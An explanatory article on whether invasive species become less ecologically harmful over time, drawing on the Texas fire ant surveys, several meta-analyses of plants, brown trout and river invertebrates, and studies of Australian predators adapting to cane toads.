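# Decline in the ecological impact of invasive species with time since arrival

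## What an invader's impact is and how it can fall while the invader stays

People have carried thousands of plants, animals and microbes to new parts of the world, where some have spread widely and damaged the species already living there. Ecologists have often measured that damage only once, early on. At some sites they revisited years later, the damage had shrunk, occasionally even though the invader was still common. Ecologists still disagree about how general this decline is and what causes it.

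One much-cited case is the red imported fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, a South American species that has spread through the southern United States. Around 1980 it reached the Brackenridge Field Laboratory, a 32-hectare reserve of woods and grassland in Austin, Texas, and began spreading across it at 18 to 35 metres a year. By 1987 fire ants had overrun part of the reserve and barely touched the rest, so Porter and Savignano could compare the two in *Invasion of Polygyne Fire Ants Decimates Native Ants* (1990). Polygyne colonies have many queens and keep no territorial borders against one another, which probably helps them reach high densities. At each of five infested and five uninfested sites, Porter and Savignano set eight pitfall traps, which are jars buried to the rim that walking insects fall into, and ran them for 48 hours in May, July and October. At 20 sites they also laid 152 baits,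 each a dead cricket with a few drops of sugar water, and counted the ants that came.

On infested ground, fire ants were at 94.5% of the baits and made up 99.6% of the ants in the traps. All collecting methods together found 16 ant species there, including the fire ant, compared with 32 species other than the fire ant on uninfested ground. The National Research Council's *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) reports larger differences from the same study, with 70% fewer ant species and 90% fewer native ants, probably because it compares typical sites rather than whole species lists. Numbers of other arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) were 70% lower.

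Morrison (2002), in *Long-Term Impacts of an Arthropod-Community Invasion by the Imported Fire Ant*, repeated the 1987 survey in 1999. Using the original maps, Morrison put 80 traps and 152 baits almost exactly where the old ones had been, trapping in May and baiting in early spring. By then the fire ant had colonized all the sites, but the number of ant species, the number of native ants and the diversity of the ant community no longer differed from those at the uninfested sites in 1987. Nobody had trapped the infested sites before the invasion, so the comparison was with neighbouring ground that the fire ant had not yet colonized. The usual summary, that native ants had returned to pre-invasion levels, is therefore not strictly what the study measured.

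Fire ants had become much scarcer too. The May catch fell from 4,577 fire ants to 499 at the sites they had overrun by 1987 and rose from 14 to 354 at the other sites, a fall of about four fifths across all ten. Fire ants were at 94.5% of baits on infested ground in 1987 and at roughly 40% of baits everywhere in 1999. They were still the most abundant ants on the reserve, but they no longer overwhelmed the other species. Morrison suggested that they might have depleted their own food supply or that natural enemies had begun to reduce their numbers, but could not tell which.

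The evidence for this recovery has weaknesses. The 1999 traps caught far more of nearly everything. At the sites that had been free of fire ants in 1987, beetles rose from about 4 per site to 44 and spiders from 4 to 42, which cannot be a recovery from an invasion that had not yet happened there. Morrison had left out the plastic liners used in the earlier traps, which may have affected the catch. Whatever the reason, the larger catches exaggerate the recovery in native numbers and understate the fall in fire ants. The baits are some reassurance, because they also showed species richness back at the level of uninfested ground. But at the sites invaded after 1987, six ant species had become scarcer at the baits and only the fire ant had become more common. A pesticide treatment in 1988 is a smaller concern, because fire ants usually recover from one within a year or two.

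Some losses lasted. The fire ant's close relative *Solenopsis geminata* was down to about a dozen colonies in one isolated spot. Collectors had recorded 57 ant species on the reserve before 1989, and Morrison found 49, though several of the missing species are rare or hard to see and may have been overlooked. Morrison also warned against concluding that the harm done by invasive ants will "simply disappear with time", because the study covered one reserve that was less disturbed than much of the land the ant has invaded.

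### Range, abundance and per capita effect

A non-native species is one that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, outside its native range. It becomes an invasive species, or invader, when it has established itself and spread from the place of introduction. Ricciardi, Hoopes and colleagues (2013), in *Progress toward understanding the ecological impacts of nonnative species*, note that ecologists disagree on whether "invasive" should also imply harm. It should not when the question is whether harm fades, because a species that became harmless would then no longer count as invasive.

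Impact means a measurable change that an invader causes in native species, communities or ecosystem processes such as nutrient cycling. Residence time is the number of years since the invader arrived, and it depends on which place is meant. In 1999, for example, the fire ant had been in the United States for several decades, on the Austin reserve for about 19 years, and on some of the trapping sites for at most 12.

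The standard way of breaking impact down is a formula that Parker and colleagues proposed in 1999:

impact = range × abundance × per capita effect, or I = R × A × E

Range is the total area the invader occupies outside its native home. Abundance is how many individuals, or how much living mass, it has per unit of that area. The per capita effect is what one individual, or one unit of mass, does. The specific effect needs to be stated each time because a single invader can have many. Zebra mussels, for example, filter food out of the water and also build clusters of shells that alter the habitat. Ricciardi and colleagues point out that the choice of effect can change both the size and the direction of the measured impact. Successful spread also doesn't guarantee a large impact. The dandelion, their example, is widespread and abundant but doesn't necessarily disrupt the ecosystems it enters.

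Suppose an invasive predator occupies 100 square kilometres at 50 animals per square kilometre, and each animal eats 2 native prey a year. Together they eat 100 × 50 × 2 = 10,000 prey a year. If the prey learn to avoid the predator, and each predator then catches only 0.5 a year, the total falls to 2,500 even though the number of predators hasn't changed.

A disease that killed three quarters of the predators would also bring the toll down to 2,500, with each survivor still eating 2 prey a year. Someone who counted only dead prey could not tell whether the predators had become scarcer or each had become less harmful. The difference matters because harm that fell through scarcity can return as soon as the predators do, whereas a fall in per capita effect means that native species are coping with an invader still present in full numbers. Total impact also depends on range. If the less harmful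 predator spread to 400 square kilometres at the same density, the total toll would return to 10,000, even though each square kilometre would still lose only a quarter of what it used to. Strayer (2012), in *Eight questions about invasions and ecosystem functioning*, argues that total impact should generally rise over time because ranges typically keep expanding for decades or centuries.

The National Research Council lists several difficulties in applying the formula to real invasions: ecologists seldom measure per capita effects in the field, the three terms are not independent of each other, and each individual's effect can vary with how crowded the invaders are. Ecologists also long lacked a practical method for estimating the terms. *G-IRAE*, a later generalization of the formula, includes regression models meant to provide one.

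Crowding matters most when trying to detect a change in per capita effect. *Disentangling the abundance–impact relationship for invasive species* (Bradley, Laginhas and colleagues, 2019) combined 1,258 studies from 201 papers that related an invader's abundance to the state of native species. Where the invader was higher in the food chain than the natives, as a predator is, the first few invaders did most of the damage, and native populations declined by 44% on average as invaders went from few to many. Where the invader and natives were at the same level, mostly as competitors, the average decline was 20%, and measures of the whole community, such as its diversity, fell roughly in a straight line. Halving the numbers of an abundant predator may therefore help its prey very little. Damage per invader will also change as the invader becomes more or less common, even if neither the invader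 nor the natives change their behaviour. A fair test for a change in per capita effect therefore has to compare early and late invaders at similar densities.

The Texas fire ant is best labelled a mixed case. Native ants recovered while the invader remained, but the invader had also declined by four fifths, and nobody has measured whether the effect of each fire ant changed. If the damage to native ants was proportional to fire ant numbers, that decline could account for most of the recovery, and ten sites might well be too few to reveal the remaining damage. If the first few fire ants did most of the damage, the pattern Bradley and colleagues found for invasive animals and native populations at the same level of the food chain, a full recovery would be surprising, and something else must have changed as well. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

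### Rate of harm and accumulated loss

The 10,000 prey in the invented case are a yearly rate of harm. Accumulated loss is the total damage not yet repaired. The rate and the accumulated loss can move in opposite directions for a long time. In the table, which is also invented, the predator kills fewer prey each year, while extra births among the surviving prey replace 2,000 animals a year.

| Year | Prey killed that year (rate of harm) | Prey replaced that year | Prey still missing at year's end (accumulated loss) |
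|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 2,000 | 17,500 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| 6 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 17,500 |

By year 5 the rate of harm has fallen by three quarters, but the accumulated loss is at its peak. The loss begins to shrink only in year 6, when the rate of killing drops below the rate of recovery. A species that has disappeared altogether does not recover, so its loss remains however little harm the invader later does.

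Field studies do not always make clear whether they have measured the rate of harm or the accumulated loss. A count of native species at an invaded site shows the loss accumulated by the day of the survey, while a count of prey in predators' stomachs is much closer to a rate. Two teams studying the same invasion could therefore reach different but correct conclusions, one that the rate of harm was falling and the other that the accumulated loss was growing.

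### Acute and chronic phases

*Understanding the long-term effects of species invasions* (Strayer, Eviner and colleagues, 2006), the review that did most to draw ecologists' attention to time since arrival, also opens with the fire ant. Strayer and colleagues wrote that ecologists who saw only the early invasion would have called the ant devastating, while those who came 12 years later would have called it benign. (They did not mention there that the ant's own numbers had collapsed.) They proposed dividing an invasion into an acute phase, just after the species arrives, and a chronic phase, once ecological and evolutionary responses have set in. They did not say how many years either phase lasts, and data for estimating this were scarce. Of the 199 recent studies they checked, 40% did not state how long ago the invasion had begun.

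Strayer and colleagues proposed that an invader's effect depends on how abundant it is and how much it differs from the species already present, for instance in its diet or chemical defences. Both can change over time. They sorted the causes of these changes into four classes, which they admitted were somewhat arbitrary.

Most changes in the invader itself are likely to make it more harmful. Natural selection should adapt it to its new surroundings and so help it multiply. For example, tallow trees grown in Texas from North American seed grew faster and made fewer defensive tannins than trees grown beside them from seed collected in their native Asia. This is presumably because the American trees' ancestors had left their specialized enemies behind.

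Strayer and colleagues expected most of the decline in impact to come from changes in the invaded community. Some of these changes reduce the invader's abundance. At Long Point Bay in Ontario, waterfowl use rose from 43,200 bird-days in 1986, before zebra and quagga mussels invaded, to 3.6 million in 1997, and the ducks cut the mass of mussels by 83%. Other changes reduce the effect of each individual invader. Australian snakes that die from eating poisonous cane toads have evolved relatively smaller heads, which are too small to swallow the most dangerous toads. The community can also shift towards species that the invader hardly affects.

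Invaders tend to change the physical environment slowly and cumulatively. In an Argentine lagoon, the reefs of an invasive worm grew in size and number between 1975 and 1999, and so did their effects on water flow and sediment. Leaf litter from the melaleuca tree is gradually turning parts of the Florida Everglades from wetland into dry land. A survey in the first few years of either invasion would have missed most of these changes.

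Finally, an invader interacts with other forces acting on the ecosystem, such as weather, floods and fire. In the western United States, cheatgrass can raise or lower soil nitrogen, depending on spring rainfall. Plants that alter how fires burn may seem harmless until the first extreme fire season.

Because the four kinds of change can have opposing effects, Strayer and colleagues predicted no general decline. They wrote that impacts could increase, decrease or change in kind. Ricciardi and colleagues, however, cite this 2006 review for the statement that impacts build up quickly and then often level off or weaken. Strayer, writing alone in 2012, thought the question was still largely unanswered. He argued that many scientists assume a decline because of a small number of stories, and that the curve they have in mind usually has no scale on either axis. It matters a good deal to a reserve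 manager whether the harm eases after ten years or ten thousand, and whether by 90% or 9%.

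## What studies across many invasions have found

Since Strayer complained that the supposed curve had not been quantified, several teams have tried to quantify it by meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common measure of effect size and combines them. Two of these analyses, from 2015 and 2018, found that harm fades as an invasion ages, but two others, from 2024 and 2025, found that losses among native species grow.

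These syntheses all had to rely on poor data. Of the 199 studies that Strayer and colleagues checked for their 2006 review, 40% gave no time since invasion, most were short, and few looked at more than one point in an invasion's history. Ornelas and Lockwood (2017) similarly reported in *Temporal biases in studying invasive species' impacts* that researchers collect most measurements of impact over less than a year. Researchers can therefore rarely average many long histories in a synthesis. They usually compare a snapshot of a young invasion with a snapshot of an old one somewhere else and infer a change over time from the difference.

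### How ecologists look for a change over time

Researchers can study 30 years of change without waiting 30 years by using a chronosequence, a set of sites invaded at different dates and compared at one time. Strayer and colleagues give the example of Monterey pine plantations in New Zealand, where comparing stands of different ages showed how the numbers of native and non-native plant species changed as a plantation grew older. The method works if the sites differ only in age. This condition is hard to meet because invaders often appear first near ports and roads or on disturbed ground.

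Suppose an invasive shrub removes three native plant species from every plot within a year of arriving and then does no further damage. It reached the roadsides 30 years ago, where each plot had 15 native species, and the forest interior 5 years ago, where each plot had 25. A survey today would find 12 native species per plot in the old invasion and 22 in the young one. That ten-species difference existed before the shrub arrived, but a surveyor could mistake it for damage done over the extra 25 years. If the shrub had instead reached the most species-rich ground first, the oldest sites would appear to have recovered. Comparing each site with nearby uninvaded ground removes much of the problem, because it shows a loss of three species in both places.

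Repeat surveys avoid this by returning to the same place, as Morrison did with the fire ants in Texas. But anything else that changed between visits can be mistaken for an effect of time, including the weather and, as Morrison's traps showed, the equipment. A decline can also appear because ecologists often choose to study an invasion whose damage is striking. If part of that damage reflected a bad year or luck in the sampling, a second visit will tend to find less of it, even if the invader has not changed.

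A before-and-after series comes from a site that researchers were already sampling regularly when an invader arrived, so the earlier samples provide the baseline that the fire ant studies lacked. Researchers still need uninvaded sites sampled in the same years to separate the invader's effect from that of a drought or a cleaner river. The arrival date is also uncertain, because a species may be present for some time before anyone catches it.

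Controlled competition experiments avoid several of these difficulties. The researcher collects an invasive plant from a site with a known invasion date and grows it beside a native plant in a pot or garden plot, then compares that native with others grown without the invader. All the plants get the same weather, and the researcher decides how many invaders to plant, so the result is close to a per capita effect. These experiments leave out most of the invasion, including how abundant the plant becomes in the field, what eats it there, and what it does to the soil over decades. They also share some of the weakness of the chronosequence. Plants from a site invaded 100 years ago may differ from plants collected at a newer site because of the local climate, or because different ancestors founded the two populations.

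In *Using space-for-time substitution and time sequence approaches in invasion ecology*, Thomaz, Agostinho and colleagues (2012) recommended combining comparisons between sites with observations through time. They applied this to two studies and judged that the conclusions would otherwise have been inaccurate or incomplete. Few of the studies in the large syntheses combined the two approaches.

### Syntheses in which harm faded

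Iacarella, Mankiewicz and Ricciardi (2015), in *Negative competitive effects of invasive plants change with time since invasion*, searched papers from 1970 to 2013 for experiments in which researchers controlled the number of invaders and also grew or kept natives without them. Too few animal studies gave the information they needed, so they analysed only plants. They used 26 studies, 16 of them from the United States. These covered 36 invasive land plants, of which 12 were grasses and 24 were other herbs and shrubs.

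For each pairing of an invader with a native they calculated a log response ratio:

LR = ln(native growth with the invader) − ln(native growth without it)

Growth here generally means the average mass of the native plants. An LR of 0 means that the invader made no difference. Raising *e* to the power of the LR gives growth as a fraction of normal, so an LR of −0.69 means that the natives grew half as much as normal. The logarithm is convenient because a halving and a doubling count as equally large effects in opposite directions.

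Iacarella and colleagues then fitted a line to each group of invaders, using the residence time at the site where the researchers had collected the plants:

grasses: LR = −1.227 + 0.005 × years

other plants: LR = −0.722 + 0.001 × years

For a grass that has just arrived, LR is −1.227, and *e* to that power is 0.29, so natives growing beside it reach about 29% of their normal growth. For a grass from a site invaded 100 years ago, LR is −1.227 + 0.5 = −0.727, so natives reach about 48%. The same calculation for the other plants gives a much smaller change over time.

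| Years since the invader reached the site | Native growth beside grasses, as a share of normal | Native growth beside other invasive plants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 49% |
| 50 | 38% | 51% |
| 100 | 48% | 54% |

Even taken at face value, the decline is slow. After a century, the grasses still reduce their neighbours' growth by about half, and the effect of the other plants falls by about five percentage points over the same period.

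The slopes are also uncertain. For the other plants, the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.003, and the interval for the extra steepness of the grass line ran from just below zero to 0.008. The data therefore do not firmly rule out that impact declines at the same rate in both groups. With all the plants on a single line, the interval for the slope ran from just above zero to 0.004. Some decline is therefore likely, but natives beside a century-old invader could grow anywhere from barely more to about 50% more than natives beside a new one.

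The team also left out 11 of 118 data points, in which natives had grown better with the invader than without it, because the researchers in the six original studies had not attributed these results to help from the invader. Some had blamed growing conditions or an experiment that was too short. But chance errors fall on both sides of zero, so discarding only those on one side makes invaders look more harmful on average than they are. The effect on the slope depends on the ages of the discarded invasions. The true decline is steeper than the published one if most of them were old, and shallower if most were young.

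A bigger worry is that the line through the pooled data mostly compares different plant species, and the old arrivals may have been milder competitors from the start. Iacarella and colleagues knew of only two studies that had directly measured the competitive or feeding effects of one invader across populations of different ages. However, weak invaders are more likely to die out, so those still around after a century ought to be fairly strong, which should make a decline harder to find.

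The arrival dates are also rough. Only one of the 27 studies that the team initially selected stated when the invader had reached the collection site. For 18 of the others, the team took dated sightings from public databases, drew an outline around all the sightings up to each year, and used the first year in which the outline enclosed the site. If a plant went unreported for 20 years, its estimated arrival would be 20 years too late. If such errors are random, they usually flatten the estimated slope, so better dates might show a stronger decline.

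In 8 of the 26 studies, the native seed came from commercial suppliers and its history is unknown. Those natives may never have lived alongside the invader, and so may have had no chance to adapt to it. Iacarella and colleagues attribute the decline partly to changes in the invaders, though they could not test how much changes in the natives had contributed.

Studies of brown trout allow a cleaner comparison because they all involve the same invader. People have deliberately introduced this European fish to rivers and lakes around the world for about 170 years, and have kept good records. Závorka and colleagues (2018), in *The negative ecological impacts of a globally introduced species decrease with time since introduction*, pooled studies of its effects and found significant harm immediately after introduction. The harm then decreased, and after more than a century it was, on average, no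 longer statistically significant. The pattern held across regions, research methods, and levels of biological organization, such as individuals and populations.

An average effect that is no longer statistically significant has not necessarily disappeared. It can lose significance because the effect has shrunk, or because there are too few studies of old introductions to estimate it precisely. Here the effect did decrease with time, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but some harm may well remain after a century. Experiments also showed stronger effects than other kinds of study, so results from tanks and enclosures may not fully apply to a river.

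Závorka and colleagues did not establish why the harm had fallen. They thought a rapid response by native organisms, possibly including local extinction, might be important. If the most vulnerable fish disappear from a stream early on, a later study can only measure the trout's effect on whatever is left. They therefore warned against using the decline to justify neglecting invasions.

### Syntheses in which losses grew

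Soto, Macêdo and colleagues (2024), in *Divergent temporal responses of native macroinvertebrate communities to biological invasions*, had samples from before the invaders arrived, which most syntheses lack. They started with 1,816 series of samples taken from European rivers and streams between 1968 and 2020. Each series recorded the macroinvertebrates at one site, which are invertebrates large enough to see, such as insect larvae, snails and mussels. Of these series, 224 from 12 countries covered the period before the first non-native species appeared, the first five years after, and later years. The team chose five years because a longer early period would have left too few series.

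They removed the non-native species from the counts and looked at what had happened to the natives. They measured how abundant each native species was, how many species there were, and how varied the community was in its traits and ecological roles. They expressed each change as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average after the invasion − average before it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much the measurements vary within a period, and a small correction keeps short series from inflating the effect. Positive values mean the natives did better after the invasion.

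Natives gained slightly in the first five years, with a pooled effect of +0.08 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.126), and later fell slightly below where they started, with an effect of −0.052 (−0.099 to −0.005). The average effect over both periods was 0.030 and not distinguishable from zero, so anyone who ignored time would have concluded that the invaders had no effect.

These effects are small. In a stream that averages 30 native species with a standard deviation of 5, an effect of +0.08 would be a gain of 0.4 species, and −0.052 would be a loss of about a quarter of a species. Effects varied a great deal between sites, and some streams must have fared much worse than the average. But the change of direction is more striking than the size of the loss.

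The results for individual measures are harder to interpret. Soto and colleagues report late values of −0.106 for abundance and species numbers combined and −0.191 for measures of traits and roles. These appear to be changes from the early period rather than from before the invasion, because otherwise both would be too negative to fit the pooled figure of −0.052. If so, abundance and species numbers rose by 0.096 and then fell by 0.106, ending almost exactly where they began, while the variety of traits and roles ended about 0.17 below its starting point and accounted for most of the lasting loss.

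Soto and colleagues suggest that native species might do better at first because a new species can provide food or habitat, as zebra mussels do with their beds of shells, and may take some years to become common enough to do harm. They also mention that native species that turn up only now and then could have inflated the early counts.

The later decline also has other possible explanations. About half of the 224 series contained more than one non-native species. If a second invader arrived in the eighth year, its damage would count as late damage even though that invasion was new. The analysis compared each river with its own past, without uninvaded rivers as controls, and did not account for pollution, river restoration, climate change or non-native fish. The native species in these rivers probably did decline, but it is much less clear that they declined because individual invasions were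 getting older.

The broadest synthesis is by Thakur and colleagues (2025), who pooled 775 studies in *Science*. They found that native plant diversity declined further the longer invasive plants had been present, whereas effects on the soil, such as changes in its carbon and nutrients, often weakened after roughly 6 to 10 years. The University of Bern's *Global study reveals tempo of invasive species' impacts* (2025) recommends that managers act fast against some kinds of damage and patiently monitor others.

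The result for plant diversity is the most direct challenge to the idea that harm fades. It rests on a large body of evidence and concerns the outcome conservationists care about most. Because most of the studies were short, however, the trend over time comes largely from comparing different invasions of different ages, a weakness shared with the plant experiments. If plants tended to invade damaged, species-poor land first, and researchers chose their uninvaded comparison plots badly, older invasions could look more harmful than they are, which could inflate the trend. This bias would not easily explain why plant losses deepen while effects on soil fade, unless it affected the two measurements differently.

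The shrinking difference between invaded and uninvaded soil doesn't necessarily mean less harm, either, because whether extra nitrogen or carbon is harmful depends on the place. The finding also seems to conflict with the expectation of Strayer and colleagues that changes to the physical environment would build up slowly. Both can be right, since the average effect of many invaders can fall while a few, such as the melaleuca trees in the Everglades, keep altering the ground beneath them for decades.

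### A decline over years of publication

Crystal-Ornelas and Lockwood (2020) gathered 240 articles, published from 1999 to 2016, on whether places with invasive species have fewer native ones. They did a cumulative meta-analysis, adding the articles in order of publication and recalculating the average effect as they went. The average loss of native species shrank as later articles were added, a pattern researchers call a "decline effect". Because the articles were ordered by publication date and not by time since the invaders arrived, this result is not evidence that an invasion's impact fades.

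The years are years of publication, not years since each invasion began. An article from 2016 may describe an invasion that began in 2013, while one from 1999 may describe an invasion that began in 1850. A shrinking average therefore means that later articles reported smaller losses, which can happen without any invader becoming less harmful. Ecologists may have studied the most destructive invaders first, and journals may have preferred dramatic results when the subject was new.

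Crystal-Ornelas and Lockwood checked whether time since invasion explained the decline in the average loss of native species, and found that the decline appeared regardless of it. Ageing invasions are therefore an unlikely explanation for the decline. This result doesn't show whether old invasions do less harm than young ones, which is a different comparison. Their firmest finding was that invasions do reduce the number of native species. By 2007 there was enough evidence that unpublished studies were unlikely to reverse the direction of this result, and by 2016 the average was 21% fewer native species.

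The decline effect could also bias studies of residence time. When one team studies an invaded site ten years after another, the invasion is ten years older. If later publications report smaller effects because research fashions have changed, older invasions will therefore seem a little milder. This could matter for a trend over 10 or 20 years, but it can't explain much of one that spans a century or more, because the publications cover only a few decades.

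### Whether the results can be reconciled

Perhaps the syntheses disagree because they measured different things.

| Synthesis | What the researchers measured | Change with time |
|---|---|---|
| Iacarella and colleagues | Growth of native plants beside a controlled number of invaders | Harm falls slowly |
| Závorka and colleagues | Various effects of brown trout | Harm falls, and is not significant after a century |
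| Soto and colleagues | Abundance, number and variety of native river animals | A small gain, then a small loss |
| Thakur and colleagues | Diversity of native plants | Loss deepens |
| Thakur and colleagues | Soil carbon and nutrients | Change often fades after 6 to 10 years |

This explanation works fairly well for plants. The experiments fix the number of invaders at what the researcher planted, so they can show whether each invader has become a weaker competitor, but not whether the invaders have become more abundant. A count of native species in the field reflects both changes, as well as the losses accumulated since the invasion began. Each invasive plant could therefore be becoming less harmful while the total damage to the community increases.

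The fitted decline is small enough that an invader's spread could outweigh it. On the line for grasses, a newly arrived invader reduces native growth by 71%, and one from a site invaded 20 years ago reduces it by 68%. If the grass spread from 10% of a meadow to 40% over those 20 years, and natives suffered only where it grew, the loss of native growth across the meadow would rise from about 7% to about 27%, hiding the weaker effect of each plant. On these figures, a fall in per capita effect could offset the growth in abundance only after the invader had stopped spreading, and then only over many decades.

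The bloody-red shrimp, an invasive freshwater crustacean, provides a small direct test. Among the earlier studies that Iacarella and colleagues list, a controlled experiment found that shrimp from a site invaded five years earlier had less effect on their prey than shrimp from a site invaded three years earlier. In the field, where impact also depends on abundance, the shrimp's impact on the diversity of that prey rose with time. Two sites invaded two years apart are very weak evidence, but the result matches what the explanation predicts. The rest of the list also fits, since the only other controlled experiment found a decline and five of the six field comparisons found rising impact.

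Speek, Schaminée and colleagues (2015), in *Local dominance of exotic plants declines with residence time*, found that non-native plants become less dominant locally the longer they have been present. If both the number of invading plants and the effect of each plant eventually fall, the yearly harm must fall too. Plant diversity could still decline for a time, because native populations already too small to sustain themselves may take years to disappear.

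Brown trout fit this explanation less well. If only per capita effects faded, studies of whole populations and communities should still have found harm, but Závorka and colleagues found the same decline at different levels of organization. The way the invasions began may partly explain the contrast with the European rivers. People released trout deliberately, often in large numbers, and a large predator can start eating native animals on the day it arrives. A non-native snail or shrimp usually reaches a river in small numbers and needs years to multiply, so its impact would probably start near zero, while that of trout would start high. Soto and colleagues also had at most a few decades of data, whereas the average effect of trout remained significant for more than a century. A more troubling possibility, which the averages cannot rule out, is that the impact of trout declined because native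 species went locally extinct.

Soil is a different kind of exception. The amount of carbon or nitrogen in the ground builds up or runs down over time, as the number of native species does, so a simple contrast between yearly harm and accumulated loss would not predict that soil recovers while species loss worsens. A possible reason is that soil constantly exchanges carbon and nutrients with plants, air and water and can gradually recover once the inputs change, whereas a plant that has vanished from a site has to return from somewhere else. This is a guess, and the pooled trends alone do not test it.

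Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Thakur and colleagues in 2026. The closest paper is *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026), which examines how native communities affect invaders rather than how invaders affect them. Biotic resistance is how much a native community holds an invader back, for example through competition or animals that eat it. The paper combined 240 experimental studies and found that non-native plants did clearly worse where native communities resisted them, with an average Hedges' *g* of −0.77. Resistance first weakened with the invader's residence time in the region and strengthened again only after about 200 years.

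This suggests that native communities do not adapt quickly to invaders, but the evidence for the curve is thin. The term that makes it bend had a *P* value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the dates often came from a database of first records for whole countries. Part of the early weakening may also have arisen because plants that met strong resistance tended to die out, leaving the more successful ones to be studied. Sheppard and colleagues built a mathematical model in which this happens while the invaders also evolve, and the natives later adapt and catch up.

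Resistance (how well natives hold back an invader) differs from impact (how much the invader harms natives), and the experiments differ accordingly. Sheppard and colleagues accepted competition experiments only if the natives were established before the invader arrived. Iacarella and colleagues chose, where timing varied, treatments in which the two started at the same stage. A plant could therefore come to harm its neighbours less over a century, as the older synthesis suggests, while its neighbours also became worse at stopping it.

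## How native species adapt to an invader

An invader can become less harmful because native species adapt to it. Iacarella and colleagues could not tell from the plant experiments they pooled how much of the slow decline in harm was due to this adaptation. In the synthesis by Sheppard and colleagues, native plant communities took around two centuries to become more resistant. Studies of single species have found much faster changes, sometimes within a few years of the invader's arrival.

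Ecologists call a native species naive if it has no effective response to an invader unlike anything it has met before. A species loses its naivety fastest when individuals learn, or adjust their bodies or habits, during their lives. Some animals can also copy others that have already learned. Genetic evolution is usually slowest, because inherited defences become common only as individuals without them die or fail to breed.

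Much of the best evidence comes from Australian predators that eat frogs. In 1935 people released the cane toad, a large South American species, in Queensland to control insect pests of sugar cane. It has since spread over more than 1.2 million square kilometres. Its skin glands contain poisons that act on the heart, and Australia has no native toads, so the local predators had never encountered these poisons. In the thesis *Evolution and impact of invasive species* (2004), Phillips counted 49 snake species at risk. Phillips tested ten species for resistance, and most were poorly equipped to survive the dose they were likely to swallow.

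### Learning and other changes within a lifetime

An animal that falls ill after eating something new will often refuse that food afterwards, a response called conditioned taste aversion. One bout of nausea can be enough, so a lizard that survives eating a small toad early in life may never eat a large one.

Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine (2020), in *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*, tested for this aversion in two species of monitor, a group of large predatory lizards. Some of their 41 sites were still free of toads, and the others had had toads for between 5 and 84 years. They offered lace monitors on the east coast a chicken neck and a toad leg, and yellow-spotted monitors in the tropical north an egg, a sardine and a toad leg. Of the 71 lizards that ate something, 96% took the harmless food. At toad-free sites 60% ate the toad leg, but at sites with toads none did, however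 recently the toads had arrived.

A change that fast suggests learning, but the trials can't confirm it. About 40% of the lizards at toad-free sites had also refused the leg, so the survivors would have behaved the same way if toads had killed every lizard willing to eat them. Separate training results suggest that monitors can learn, because lizards that researchers trained with non-lethal doses of toad poison survived the toads' arrival better than untrained ones.

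Learning from a poisonous meal helps only a predator that survives it. In *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, Phillips and Shine (2006) tested whether 16 red-bellied black snakes from toad-free areas could learn to avoid poisoned prey. They first offered each snake dead mice and dead skinks, then laced one meal with toad poison. The dose was 65% of the amount that would kill half of such snakes, and enough to more than halve a snake's speed for over a day. Afterwards the snakes ate the same kind of prey as readily as before. In the wild they would seldom get this chance to learn, because few toads are big enough to make a black snake ill but too small to kill it.

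American garter snakes, some of which live alongside poisonous newts, do learn from a single bad meal, so the ability to learn may depend on a species' history. It may also improve after an invasion, since *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports that fish living with cane toads were better at learning to avoid them.

A learned aversion can also lapse. Some yellow-spotted monitors that had learned to refuse sausages made of toad flesh later ate toads. In other trials, yellow-spotted monitors with no previous experience of toads always ate a second toad after eating one, while lace monitors never did.

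A native species' existing habits do not always protect it from an invader. The death adder, an Australian snake, kills a native frog and waits for the frog's chemical defences to break down before eating it. Hagman, Phillips and Shine explain in *Fatal attraction* that this tactic leaves the adder vulnerable to cane toads. Even a toad that has been dead for a long time holds enough poison to kill a predator.

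Native species can adjust their bodies as well as their behaviour. Biologists call such changes plastic when the same genes produce different results in different surroundings. Strayer and colleagues give the example of a small crustacean, *Sida crystallina*, that makes haemoglobin when it lives in the oxygen-poor water under an invasive floating plant. Such a response can begin at once and does not depend on any animals dying, but it works only if the animal already has the ability to make the change.

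### Learning from other animals

Copying can spread a defence through a group much faster than if each animal had to discover it alone. An animal learns the defence by seeing another react to the danger. In *Cultural transmission of enemy recognition* (1978), Curio, Ernst and Vieth let one blackbird watch another mob an owl, but hid the owl from the watcher, which saw a harmless stuffed bird instead. The watcher then began to mob the stuffed bird, and the habit passed down a chain of six blackbirds.

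Snakes and monitor lizards probably learn little by copying other animals, because they grow up without parents to copy and mostly live alone. A deadly poison also leaves few experienced animals to learn from, and a predator ignoring a toad gives an onlooker little to see. Copying is more plausible in mammals and birds that raise their young, but the habit has to pass to every new generation, so it can be lost if a population crash kills most of the experienced adults. For the cane toad's predators, the evidence for individual learning and for inheritance is much stronger than the evidence for copying.

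### Genetic evolution in the toad's predators

A snake swallows its prey whole, so the size of its head limits the size of toad it can eat. Larger snakes have smaller heads relative to their bodies, so the biggest toad they can swallow gives them less poison per unit of body weight. If toads are killing snakes, the survivors should tend to be longer and have relatively smaller heads.

Phillips and Shine (2004), in *Adapting to an invasive species*, tested this prediction on preserved specimens of four snake species, collected over more than 80 years. They estimated how long toads had been present where each snake came from, and allowed for latitude, rainfall and temperature. In the two species most at risk, the red-bellied black snake and the green tree snake, heads became steadily smaller and bodies steadily longer with time since the toads' arrival. In two species at low risk, the swamp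 snake and the keelback, neither trait changed consistently. A general shift in climate or in collecting habits should have affected all four species, so the difference is good evidence that toads were responsible. But preserved specimens cannot show whether the snakes inherited their smaller heads.

Phillips and Shine's later study of black snakes came closer to testing inheritance. They took 12 snakes from two places where toads had been present for 40 to 60 years and 12 from two places without toads, at least 410 kilometres away. They offered each snake a dead frog and, three days apart, a dead toad with its largest poison glands cut out. All 24 ate the frog, but only six ate the toad, all from the toad-free areas. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, but with only 12 snakes from the exposed populations, the true share of toad-eaters there could still be as high as a fifth.

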